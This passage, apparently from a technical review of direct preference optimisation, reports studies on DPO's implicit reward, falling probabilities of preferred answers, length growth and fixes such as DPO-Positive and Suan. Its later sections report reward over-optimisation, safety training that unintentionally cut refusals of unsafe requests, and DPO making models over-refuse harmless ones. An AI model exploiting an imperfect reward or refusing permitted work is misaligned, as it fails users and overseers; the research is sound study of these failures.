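| Code Llama size | Fine-tuning only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO produced no gain with the smallest model and a gain of 5.8 points with the largest. One reason may be that a stronger model finds a correct program more often, and PPO has nothing to reinforce until the model finds one. Iterative DPO scored lower than plain fine-tuning at every model size. These results come from a single task with an almost perfect reward, and the largest policy in any of these comparisons has 34 billion parameters. On preference data, the reward model makes mistakes that a stronger policy may be better at exploiting, so PPO's advantage might not grow with model size in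 the same way.

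## Tests of the implicit reward as a judge of answers

A model trained with DPO can also score answers. The score is the implicit reward, and computing it takes one pass through the trained model and one through the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model predicted unseen preferences better than this score did, although both models were trained on the same preference pairs.

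Researchers usually measure a reward's accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The result matters for the policy because the definition of the implicit reward can be rearranged into

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r̂(x, y)/β ).

The implicit reward reflects every change that training made to the policy. If it scores a bad answer one point above a good one and β is 0.1, training has multiplied the odds of the bad answer against the good one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Some developers also use the implicit reward to label new answers for further rounds of training, which can spread its mistakes.

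### Early signs of weak generalisation

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary reward model on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same order of training pairs for both. The implicit reward was less accurate on unseen pairs at three model sizes and with four random seeds. One suggested reason is that the ordinary reward model's loss applies only to the final token, while DPO's applies to every token.

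Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether the gap between implicit and explicit rewards depends on how far the test data differ from the training data. They trained both kinds of reward on three data sets, using two Gemma models and one Mistral model with two to seven billion parameters. On unseen pairs from the same data set, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52 per cent of the experiments, nearly a tie. On pairs from other data sets, it was more accurate in over 90 per cent. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by a modest 3 per cent on average and by 7 per cent at most. It also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model writing the answers changed.

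### The same model with two ways to read the reward

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward, starting from the same language model and using the same pairs and the same Bradley–Terry loss. An added layer, called a linear head, computes the explicit reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's hidden representation of the prompt and answer. The implicit reward comes from the model's log-probabilities, as in DPO.

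The experiments used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with one to eight billion parameters, and three random seeds for each. The training data were 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and both rewards ranked more than 99 per cent of these correctly. For some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the unseen answers. The average accuracies were as follows.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
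|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unseen | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward won all 18 match-ups on the unseen and paraphrased UltraFeedback pairs. It won none on code and did little better than guessing on the RewardBench maths pairs.

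Razin and colleagues then trained both rewards on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect maths solutions. Both scored about 97 per cent on unseen pairs from that set. On the maths pairs in RewardBench, which contain the same kind of question in different wording, the explicit reward scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit reward 51.5. On code the implicit reward again scored higher, at 74.0 per cent against 60.4, and on the chat pairs neither reached 50 per cent.

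Each test set has only about 200 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of around three points. All the models were also tested on the same pairs, so the 18 match-ups are not 18 independent results. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points on chat or 47 on reworded maths. The explicit reward led even on UltraFeedback's own unseen pairs, where Lin and colleagues had found a tie. The small training set may explain this difference, since Shi and colleagues found that the explicit reward's advantage grew as labels became scarcer.

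### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to what a single training step does to answers outside the training pair. To make the mathematics manageable, they freeze the part of the network that computes hidden representations and train only the last layer. For the explicit reward, a step on a winner y_w and a loser y_l changes the reward of another answer y′ to the same prompt by

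η g × h(y′) · ( h(y_w) − h(y_l) ),

where h is an answer's hidden representation, η is the learning rate and g is a positive weight that shrinks as the reward learns the pair. The reward of y′ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the winner's than with the loser's. These representations tend to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the winner usually gains too, even if it shares no words with it.

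The implicit reward depends on the last layer of the language model, which holds a separate row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that the possible answers are "yes", "sure", "no" and "never", that each starts with probability 0.25, and that β is 1. Training on "yes" against "no" raises the row for "yes" and lowers the row for "no", and the other two rows stay as they were. If the logit of "yes" rises by 1 and that of "no" falls by 1, the results are:

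| Answer | New probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.534 | 0.760 |
| sure | 0.197 | −0.240 |
| never | 0.197 | −0.240 |
| no | 0.072 | −1.240 |

"Sure" means the same as the winning answer, but its implicit reward has fallen because the probabilities must add up to one, and it now has the same implicit reward as "never". Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-token answers with frozen representations, the implicit reward ranks unseen tokens no better than chance, however long training lasts. The explicit reward can rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

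For longer answers, every token of the new answer interacts with every token of the winner. Each interaction is the product of the similarity between the two preceding contexts and a coefficient

ρ = m − p − q + s.

Here m is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, p and q are the probabilities of each token in the other's context, and s measures how much the model's predictions in the two contexts overlap. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.4 each and a third word 0.2. Then s is 0.36, and ρ is 0.56 for a matching token but −0.44 for "yes" against "sure". The coefficient is most likely to be negative for two different words that fit equally well in the same place, such as synonyms. The rejected answer's tokens have the opposite effect, so paraphrases of that answer can gain reward.

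A small experiment that trained every parameter produced an extreme version of this. Prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred answers agreed, in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes". Both rewards ranked the original phrases perfectly, including on new prompts. When Razin and colleagues substituted phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward still scored 100 per cent, but the implicit reward scored about 2. Chance is 50 per cent, so the implicit reward systematically ranked disagreement above agreement. The wording may have contributed, since both new agreeing phrases begin with "My", as did two of the four phrases that training had pushed down. That would also be reliance on surface tokens, but it makes the 2 per cent a poor guide to ordinary paraphrases, on which the implicit reward scored 57.9.

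Other differences between the two rewards do not account for the gap. It remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, and when they trained the explicit reward on the representations of all the answer's tokens instead of only the last. They also asked the model whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward is also based on a token probability, but it generalised much like the linear head, with 71.4 per cent on unseen UltraFeedback pairs. The implicit reward therefore generalises worse because it scores an answer by the probability of the answer's own words.

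The theory explains the chat results better than those on code and maths. It predicts that the explicit reward will lose its advantage when the subject changes completely, but it does not predict the implicit reward's 22-point lead, which Razin and colleagues leave unexplained.

### Judging a route without being able to find one

Another explanation for the implicit reward's weakness is that the same model has to both write and judge answers. Raising an answer's implicit reward also raises its probability, so a DPO-trained model seems to have to learn to write good answers to recognise them. If writing is harder than judging, a DPO-trained model should judge worse than a model that only has to judge.

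Razin and colleagues show that this reasoning fails. Suppose training multiplies the odds of every correct answer, relative to the incorrect ones, by exp(δ/β). Every correct answer then has an implicit reward δ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of a correct answer rises by at most the same factor. With δ = β = 1, a model that solved a problem once in a million attempts before training would rank answers perfectly afterwards and still solve the problem fewer than three times in a million.

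Researchers tested the implicit reward on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. They trained the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward. But the implicit-reward model could not write a valid route for any network, including those it had trained on.

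That zero comes from one attempt per network, or 1,200 attempts in each run. In a network with a single cycle, a random ordering of the ten points is valid once in 181,440 tries. Even a model a hundred times better than random would probably have failed every time. The experiment therefore shows that the model's ability to find routes stayed very poor while the judging became nearly perfect, but it can't show that this ability stayed the same.

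This result refutes the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate correct answers before it can recognise them, so that requirement can't explain its lower accuracy. It doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis that training with an explicit reward produces better policies because a simple rule for judging answers narrows the search for a policy. Razin and colleagues accept that a gap between judging and writing answers may still cause differences between policies trained by DPO and those trained by RLHF. The theorem shows only that a suitable model exists, not that training will find one from a limited number of comparisons, and the experiment covers one artificial task.

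A 2025 workshop paper, *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, supports the view that DPO generalises worse because it learns to generate. It also reports that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well. Its main criticism is of the softmax, which links every token in a large vocabulary, most of them rare, to every other. Removing the logarithm of the softmax from the formula made the implicit reward more effective. In the four-word example above, this change would stop "sure" from losing reward, but "sure" and "never" would still have equal rewards, since neither row of weights has moved. The new score is also no longer the log-probability ratio that connects DPO's reward to its optimal policy, so the change helps DPO more in training judges than in training policies.

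### Results from 2026

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, tests the implicit reward of an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO. The implicit reward ranked 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, while four explicit reward models of seven or eight billion parameters scored between 61.9 and 70.0. On picking the best of several answers, it scored 31.1 per cent and they scored 38.2 to 49.2. The implicit reward also did worse in the earlier results, but these are published models trained on different data, so the size of the gap is not due only to the form of the reward.

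Training the log-ratio on a different target can also make it a better reward. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trained a log-ratio to predict, from each partial solution to a reasoning problem, whether the finished solution would be correct. With a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, using this reward to choose among several solutions gave 28.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 25.1 for a reward trained by DPO. Policies trained by GRPO scored 16.3 with the new reward and 14.0 with the DPO reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that the log-ratio is not inherently unsuitable as a reward. Unlike Razin and colleagues, they did not set out to isolate the effect of the reward's form, and their reward learns from correctness labels instead of preferences.

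### Probabilities in the wrong order

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, reported that most leading preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly on common data sets. They counted a pair as correct if the policy gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This is not the accuracy of the implicit reward, because they did not divide by the reference policy's probabilities.

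The implicit reward and the policy's probabilities can rank a pair of answers differently for most of a training run. Let c be the logarithm of the ratio of the rejected answer's probability to the preferred answer's under the reference policy. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on it has fallen to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 20, that threshold is 0.127. The loss starts at 0.693, and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly as soon as the loss drops below that, so the two rankings disagree until the loss reaches 0.127. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data, the model had corrected fewer than a tenth of the wrongly ordered training pairs by the time its validation loss was lowest.

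Part of this shortfall comes from the objective itself, because the KL penalty is meant to preserve much of the reference policy's ordering. Length also contributes, since a long, good answer can easily be less probable than a short, bad one. But neither explains the whole shortfall. On one data set, four well-known models ranked 40 to 42 per cent of pairs correctly, or 53 to 54 per cent after an adjustment for length. Perfect optimisation would typically have given them between 73 and 99 per cent. One of the four, Llama 2 Chat, was trained with RLHF, so this low accuracy isn't limited to direct methods.

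### From ranking answers to writing them

A model that gets better at ranking answers does not always write better ones. Chen and colleagues tracked the Pythia model's ranking accuracy and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, during DPO training. Both rose at first. As the model moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on unseen pairs was still improving. Tang and colleagues found the same split between ranking and writing in their offline policies.

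Accuracy misses much of what makes a reward useful for training a policy. It covers only the answers in the test pairs, which may look nothing like what the policy writes. It also ignores the size of the gap between two rewards. A reward that puts good answers 0.01 above bad ones has the same accuracy as one that puts them a full point above, but it gives reinforcement learning a much weaker signal. Explicit rewards had wider gaps than implicit ones in Razin and colleagues' experiments, at 1.01 standard deviations against 0.81 on unseen UltraFeedback pairs.

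Variants of DPO can also differ in how accurately their implicit rewards rank answers without a matching difference in policy performance. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), combining DPO with supervised fine-tuning reduced the implicit reward's accuracy more than a normalised version of DPO did, but the two methods had comparable benchmark scores.

Lin and colleagues tested the link most directly by using each reward to label data for further training. They started with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 5.9 to 10.1 per cent. Two more rounds of DPO on new answers raised it to 13.9 per cent when the explicit reward labelled them and 11.1 per cent when the implicit reward did. The implicit reward had been weakest on prompts and answers that differed from its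 training data, as the new ones did, but the result comes from one small model on one benchmark.

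## Measurements of probability and reward during direct training

During a DPO run, developers can log the loss, the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, and the gap between those rewards. The loss usually falls and the gap usually grows, as intended. But the preferred answer's implicit reward often falls too, though more slowly than the rejected answer's. When this happens, the model is becoming less likely to write the answers that raters preferred. Other answers must be gaining probability, and they may be better or worse.

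### Why both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response's reward falls by 1 and the rejected response's falls by 2, the loss decreases as much as if the preferred response's reward had risen by 1 and the rejected response's had not changed.

A preferred completion can become less likely even when training works perfectly. In the earlier example with completions A, B and C, the optimal policy makes both A and C less likely, yet the loss on a comparison that A wins against C still drops from 0.693 to 0.313. The fall in A's probability is harmless because the probability went to B, which is better than either A or C.

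The same loss can also accompany a bad outcome. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model answers "No", "Yes" or "Never" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A language model computes each word's logit by multiplying its hidden representation of the text by a set of weights for that word. For simplicity, let the representation be a single number and the weights be −1 for "No", +1 for "Yes" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation in the direction of the difference between their weights, −1 − (−2) = +1. Moving it by one unit changes each logit by that word's weight, so only the logit for "Yes" rises.

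| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Third answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, both examples | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.693 |
| A preferred to C, third answer B | 0.360 | 0.053 | 0.587 | 0.313 |
| "No" preferred to "Never", third answer "Yes" | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.313 |

The example leaves out how training changes the words' own weights, and those changes favour "No". Whether "No" gains or loses overall depends on which effect is larger.

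### A fall that a good policy needs

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that implicit rewards should fall during DPO training. Their argument starts from the average implicit reward over answers sampled from the reference policy, which equals

−β × KL( π_ref ‖ π ).

This divergence averages over the reference policy's answers, so it runs in the opposite direction to the one in the penalty. It is zero at the start of training and positive as soon as the policy changes, so the average has to fall. In the example with A, B and C, the average falls to −0.229 under the optimal policy.

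The average implicit reward can fall while the reward of an individual answer rises, as B's does in this example. The argument applies to the preferred answers only if developers first fine-tuned the reference policy on them, as they often do. The preferred answers then resemble samples from the reference policy, so their average reward should also fall. Rafailov and colleagues checked this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts. When they first fine-tuned the model on the preferred summaries, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during DPO. Without that step, the rewards had no clear trend, and those of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

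A theorem from work on explicit rewards strengthens the case that the fall in average implicit reward can be healthy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal policy's gain in reward over the reference policy equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. One of these two terms is the usual penalty and the other is the fall in average implicit reward, so an optimal policy can't achieve the gain without the fall. In the example, the penalty accounts for 0.205 of the 0.434 gain and the fall for the other 0.229.

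The identity also holds for any other policy that differs from the reference, including one trained by PPO, so the fall isn't evidence of a fault specific to direct methods. But the identity doesn't show which answers gained probability. Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO after fine-tuning on the preferred answers shifts probability from everything in the data to answers outside it, and that this could cause over-fitting.

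### Probability that moves to the opposite answer

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, examined which answers gain probability when the preferred answer loses it. They call the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They describe the displacement as benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

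Their simplest experiment trained a model with DPO on one prompt, which asked for a one-word reply to a statement. They repeated it with ten randomly chosen prompts for each pair of words. The table gives the preferred word's average probability at the start of training and after its largest fall during training.

| Model | Preferred and rejected word | Preferred word's probability | Words that gained |
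|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo, 1 billion | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma, 2 billion | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

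The size of a fall in probability is a poor guide to its harm. A user would hardly notice the almost total collapse in the fourth row, because the variants differ only in capital letters or a leading space. The smaller fall for Gemma, however, sent some probability to the opposite answer.

These tests also count against several earlier explanations. Other researchers had attributed the falls to conflicts between training examples, long answers or the fine-tuning stage. But these tests used one example with one-word answers, and Razin and colleagues found similar falls in models without the fine-tuning stage. The KL identity still holds in these runs, but the link through fine-tuning on preferred answers can't explain all the falls.

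Their own explanation is the mechanism in the "No" and "Never" example. If the weights for the preferred and rejected words point in similar directions, the part they share cancels in the subtraction. What remains may have little to do with the preferred word's meaning and may line up with a word of opposite meaning. For longer answers the hidden representations matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from this, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

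CHES = H(y_w) · H(y_l) − ‖H(y_w)‖².

H(y) is the sum of the model's hidden representations just before each token of answer y. If the winning answer has H(y_w) = (2, 0), a losing answer with H(y_l) = (3, 1) gives a score of 6 − 4 = 2, and one with H(y_l) = (0, 2) gives −4. The theory predicts a larger fall for the first pair. The derivation treats the hidden representations as freely adjustable numbers and sets varying coefficients to one, so the score needed an experimental check.

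Models were trained separately on five groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each taken from a different point in a ranking by CHES score. In every model, the higher a group's scores, the more its preferred answers fell in probability. In the lowest-scoring group, the preferred answers became more likely. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final hidden representations, did not predict the falls.

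The score also depends on length. Hidden representations of different answers nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could cause harm in a realistic task. They used unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and two models that already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every request. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals ranked above other answers. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

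DPO on these pairs made both models refuse less often. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for the two-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because refusal was the only goal of the training.

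For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the pairs resembled "No" against "Never". Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores fixed this, and training then raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again.

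The filter discards at least 85 per cent of the data. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score lowest, so a developer might get much of the benefit by just removing pairs of similar answers. Displacement did not appear when the pairs came from a varied set of models and humans labelled them. The loss permits the harmful shift, but whether it happens depends largely on the choice of pairs. None of these runs used an explicit reward on the same pairs, so they don't show how PPO would have performed.

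### Win rates that rise and then fall

In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps raising its score from an imperfect reward model while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised a policy against the second model, and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

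DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies deteriorate in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each with seven values of β to vary how much drift was allowed. For 256 new posts, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set.

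The win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy increased. With the loosest penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly did best a quarter of the way through the first epoch, so repeated passes over the data can't be the cause of the decline. The one-billion-parameter model drifted furthest from the reference policy and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, as one would hope from a loss that targets a fixed gap. A win rate measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about three points, but the same rise and fall appeared across losses and model sizes, and with a Gemma model on dialogue data.

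Rafailov and colleagues fitted these win rates with the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

win rate ≈ d (a − b log d), where d = √KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here a and b are fitted constants, and for positive b the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The shared formula is therefore weak evidence that direct methods and reinforcement learning fail for the same reason.

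The falling probability of preferred answers follows the same pattern. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the drop in the preferred summaries' implicit reward, and found that the win rate rose as the drop grew, then fell after a threshold. Finding that threshold requires judging new answers, because the drop itself has no visible turning point.

### Answers that grow longer

Length is the easiest symptom to measure. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries, with β set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average,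 and smaller values of β led to longer answers.

In a dialogue run with β = 0.1, the answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at the same point. Further training raised the length and KL divergence but not the win rate. GPT-4 judged the answers and is known to favour long ones, so its bias may explain part of the early peak.

Park and colleagues found little or no relationship between implicit reward and length on the recorded answers in the training pairs. On answers that the trained policy generated, however, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in implicit reward. A developer who checked only the training pairs would miss this relationship.

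### Why the logs leave the cause open

Several mechanisms could produce these curves. One is that the DPO loss puts too little constraint on answers outside the data, as the theory of coverage predicts. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this by training a small network, which chose paths through a tree, on a single comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the comparison, and repeated DPO runs distributed it differently. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on language, although one comparison is an extreme shortage of data.

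They also suggest an explanation based on the token-level reading of DPO. At small β, the value of a partial answer is close to that of its best next token, so overestimating the value of a single token that never appears in the data can inflate the value of the partial answer. This is consistent with the greater problems at small β, but a simpler explanation is that a small β lets the model drift further from the reference model.

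The usual measures of training progress help little in choosing between these accounts, or even in deciding when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the implicit reward's accuracy and the win rate. They found a weak relation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more informative. Accuracy and loss are both measured only on the recorded answers. Sampling during training would reveal longer answers, greater drift or fewer refusals, but it wouldn't isolate the cause, because all of these change together as training proceeds.

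Finding the same curve under reinforcement learning doesn't isolate the cause either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a policy is optimal for an imperfect reward, its shortfall in true reward grows as the reward's errors increase or the penalty weakens. Over-optimisation can therefore occur with or without a separate reward model. Experiments that change one factor, such as the choice of pairs in the refusal test, are better evidence about causes than a log of an ordinary run.

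### Repairs and what they give up

The most direct fix is to stop the preferred answer's probability from falling. DPO-Positive, a 2024 variant, adds a penalty to the DPO loss whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference policy. Other variants add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, −log π_θ(y_w|x), multiplied by a chosen weight. This term pushes the answer's probability up at every step.

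With either change, the loss is no longer guaranteed to be lowest at the optimal policy. In the example with A, B and C, that policy makes A less likely because B is better. But A usually wins against C, and DPO-Positive would penalise the fall in A's probability in each of those comparisons. The likelihood term also pulls the policy away from the optimum. If its weight were very large, each answer's probability would match its share of wins. With all three pairs equally common, C has 12.9 per cent of the wins, so its probability would be 0.129 instead of 0.053, and the mean reward would be 1.41 instead of 1.53.

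In practice, the protection may outweigh this drawback. In the refusal experiment, adding the likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, although Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by filtering the pairs. Filtering leaves the loss unchanged, but the model can't learn from the discarded pairs.

A length penalty keeps more of the original derivation. Park and colleagues subtract α for every token from the reward, where α is a small constant, and apply the optimal-policy formula to the result. The loss becomes

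−log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + α|y_w| − α|y_l| ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. At α = 0.01, a winner that is 50 tokens longer than the loser starts with a margin of 0.5, which lowers the weight on its first update from 0.5 to 0.38. A winner that is 50 tokens shorter gets a weight of 0.62. Partition functions still cancel, so the loss has an exact optimum, but for a reward that charges for length. At β = 0.1, each additional token multiplies an answer's optimal probability by e^−0.1, or about 0.90, even if raters value the extra detail.

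The penalty made answers much shorter. At matched length, Park and colleagues report win rates up to about 20 per cent higher than plain DPO on dialogue and 15 per cent higher on summaries. In one two-epoch dialogue run, the penalised model kept improving and finished with a higher win rate, about half the answer length and less than 40 per cent of the drift. But when Rafailov and colleagues applied the same penalty to Reddit summaries, over-optimisation remained and may even have worsened, so it evidently takes several forms, of which length is one.

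Recent safety work continues to find that preferred answers lose probability during training. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, compared DPO, IPO and SafeDPO with their own new loss on eight model families, most with seven to twelve billion parameters. SafeDPO, introduced in 2025, uses safety labels to rank safe answers above unsafe ones and drops pairs in which both answers are unsafe. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's training logs for a Gemma 2 model, the probability of preferred answers still fell sharply under both DPO and SafeDPO.

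Their loss, Suan, largely prevented that fall. It removes the reference policy from the comparison and adds a separate penalty for each recorded answer:

−log σ( log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) + τ ) + β Σ log cosh( ½ log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ).

The sum covers the winner and the loser, and τ reduces the push on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The penalty is zero when an answer's probability is unchanged, and it is the same whether that probability halves or doubles. Cherednichenko and Klypa designed the loss by choosing its gradient, arguing that real runs rarely reach the optimum that DPO's derivation describes. Their loss therefore lacks DPO's link to the best policy under the KL penalty. The new penalty covers only recorded answers, so it doesn't directly control how probability moves among the others.

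Averaged over the models, DPO and SafeDPO gave strong protection against harmful requests, but they also made the models refuse more harmless ones and lowered the quality of other answers. IPO avoided most of this damage but added little safety. Suan came close to DPO's safety without the same losses. DPO had made models refuse too little in the SORRY-Bench experiment and made them refuse too much here. The probability of the preferred answers fell in both experiments, so tracking it would not have predicted whether a model would refuse too little or too much.

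In a further test on Llama 3.1, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed at β = 0.01, and changing β didn't reliably control how far the model drifted from the reference policy. Raising β in Suan steadily reduced that drift. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings on safety, helpfulness and over-refusal but ran the other methods with their published defaults. They also didn't test DPO-Positive, an earlier repair, or reinforcement learning with an explicit reward, so their results don't show whether Suan improves on either.

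## Experiments with token-level and step-level feedback

Most preference data contain only one judgement per pair of answers, which doesn't show which parts of each answer are good or bad. A long answer can be preferred despite a wrong sentence, and a failed proof can be sound until its last line. The token-level theorem shows that DPO can represent a separate reward for every token. It doesn't establish whether DPO identifies the important tokens from judgements of whole answers, or whether developers can add finer feedback where it doesn't.

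### What DPO finds unaided

The best-known evidence is an altered summary of a Reddit post about a job interview. In the correct version, the writer asked for a salary of 38k to 45k, was offered 38k, and considers it a great entry-level position. Rafailov and colleagues changed the offer to 250k and the position to management. They computed the implicit reward of each token using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which had been trained with DPO on preferences between whole summaries. The tokens with the two errors stood out, while the rest kept similar values. The second error stood out even though it came after the first.

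Rafailov and colleagues call this a qualitative result, and they don't count how often inserted errors stand out. Li and colleagues published a contrary example, in which a DPO model gave high scores to some bad tokens but not to some good ones. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that other researchers have found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks.

A log-ratio can also identify the relevant tokens without any preference training. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared the token probabilities of one Llama 3.1 model under two prompts, only one of which described the user, for example as a morning person. The probabilities changed mainly at tokens related to that description. So a pattern like the one in the job-offer summary shows where two policies differ, but doesn't by itself show that DPO has learned each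 token's value.

Beam search, the search over partial texts described earlier, gives a less direct but quantitative test. It should work better if the token scores are informative about unfinished summaries. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on 256 posts with three values of β, using GPT-4 as the judge. Searching with five partial texts raised the DPO model's win rate by 10 to 15 per cent, but the win rate fell with more than five. They note that other researchers got a similar gain from search with a separately trained value function. However, the baseline was the same DPO models without search, so part of the gain may be an improvement that beam search would give any language model.

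Zhao and colleagues found that token scores shift a lot during training. In a run that learned a weight for each token from these scores, only 33.6 per cent of the tokens in the top fifth early on were still there at the end, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. They take this to mean that the noise others observed belongs to early training and fades as the ranking settles. Their evidence for settling is a rising correlation with the final checkpoint, but this correlation has to reach 1 when the final checkpoint is compared with itself, and even a stable ranking could be wrong.

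### Why token scores cannot simply go into the loss

In reinforcement learning, a developer who has a score for every token can just add it to the reward. DPO has no separate reward to add it to, because the policy itself expresses the reward. Suppose that each token is treated as its own small problem, with its own reward and its own KL penalty. The optimal-policy formula then gives

r(s, a) = β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β log Z(s),

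where Z(s) is the partition function of the partial text s. Two answers to one prompt share their partial texts only until they diverge. After that, each answer has its own values of Z(s), and subtracting one answer from the other no longer removes them.

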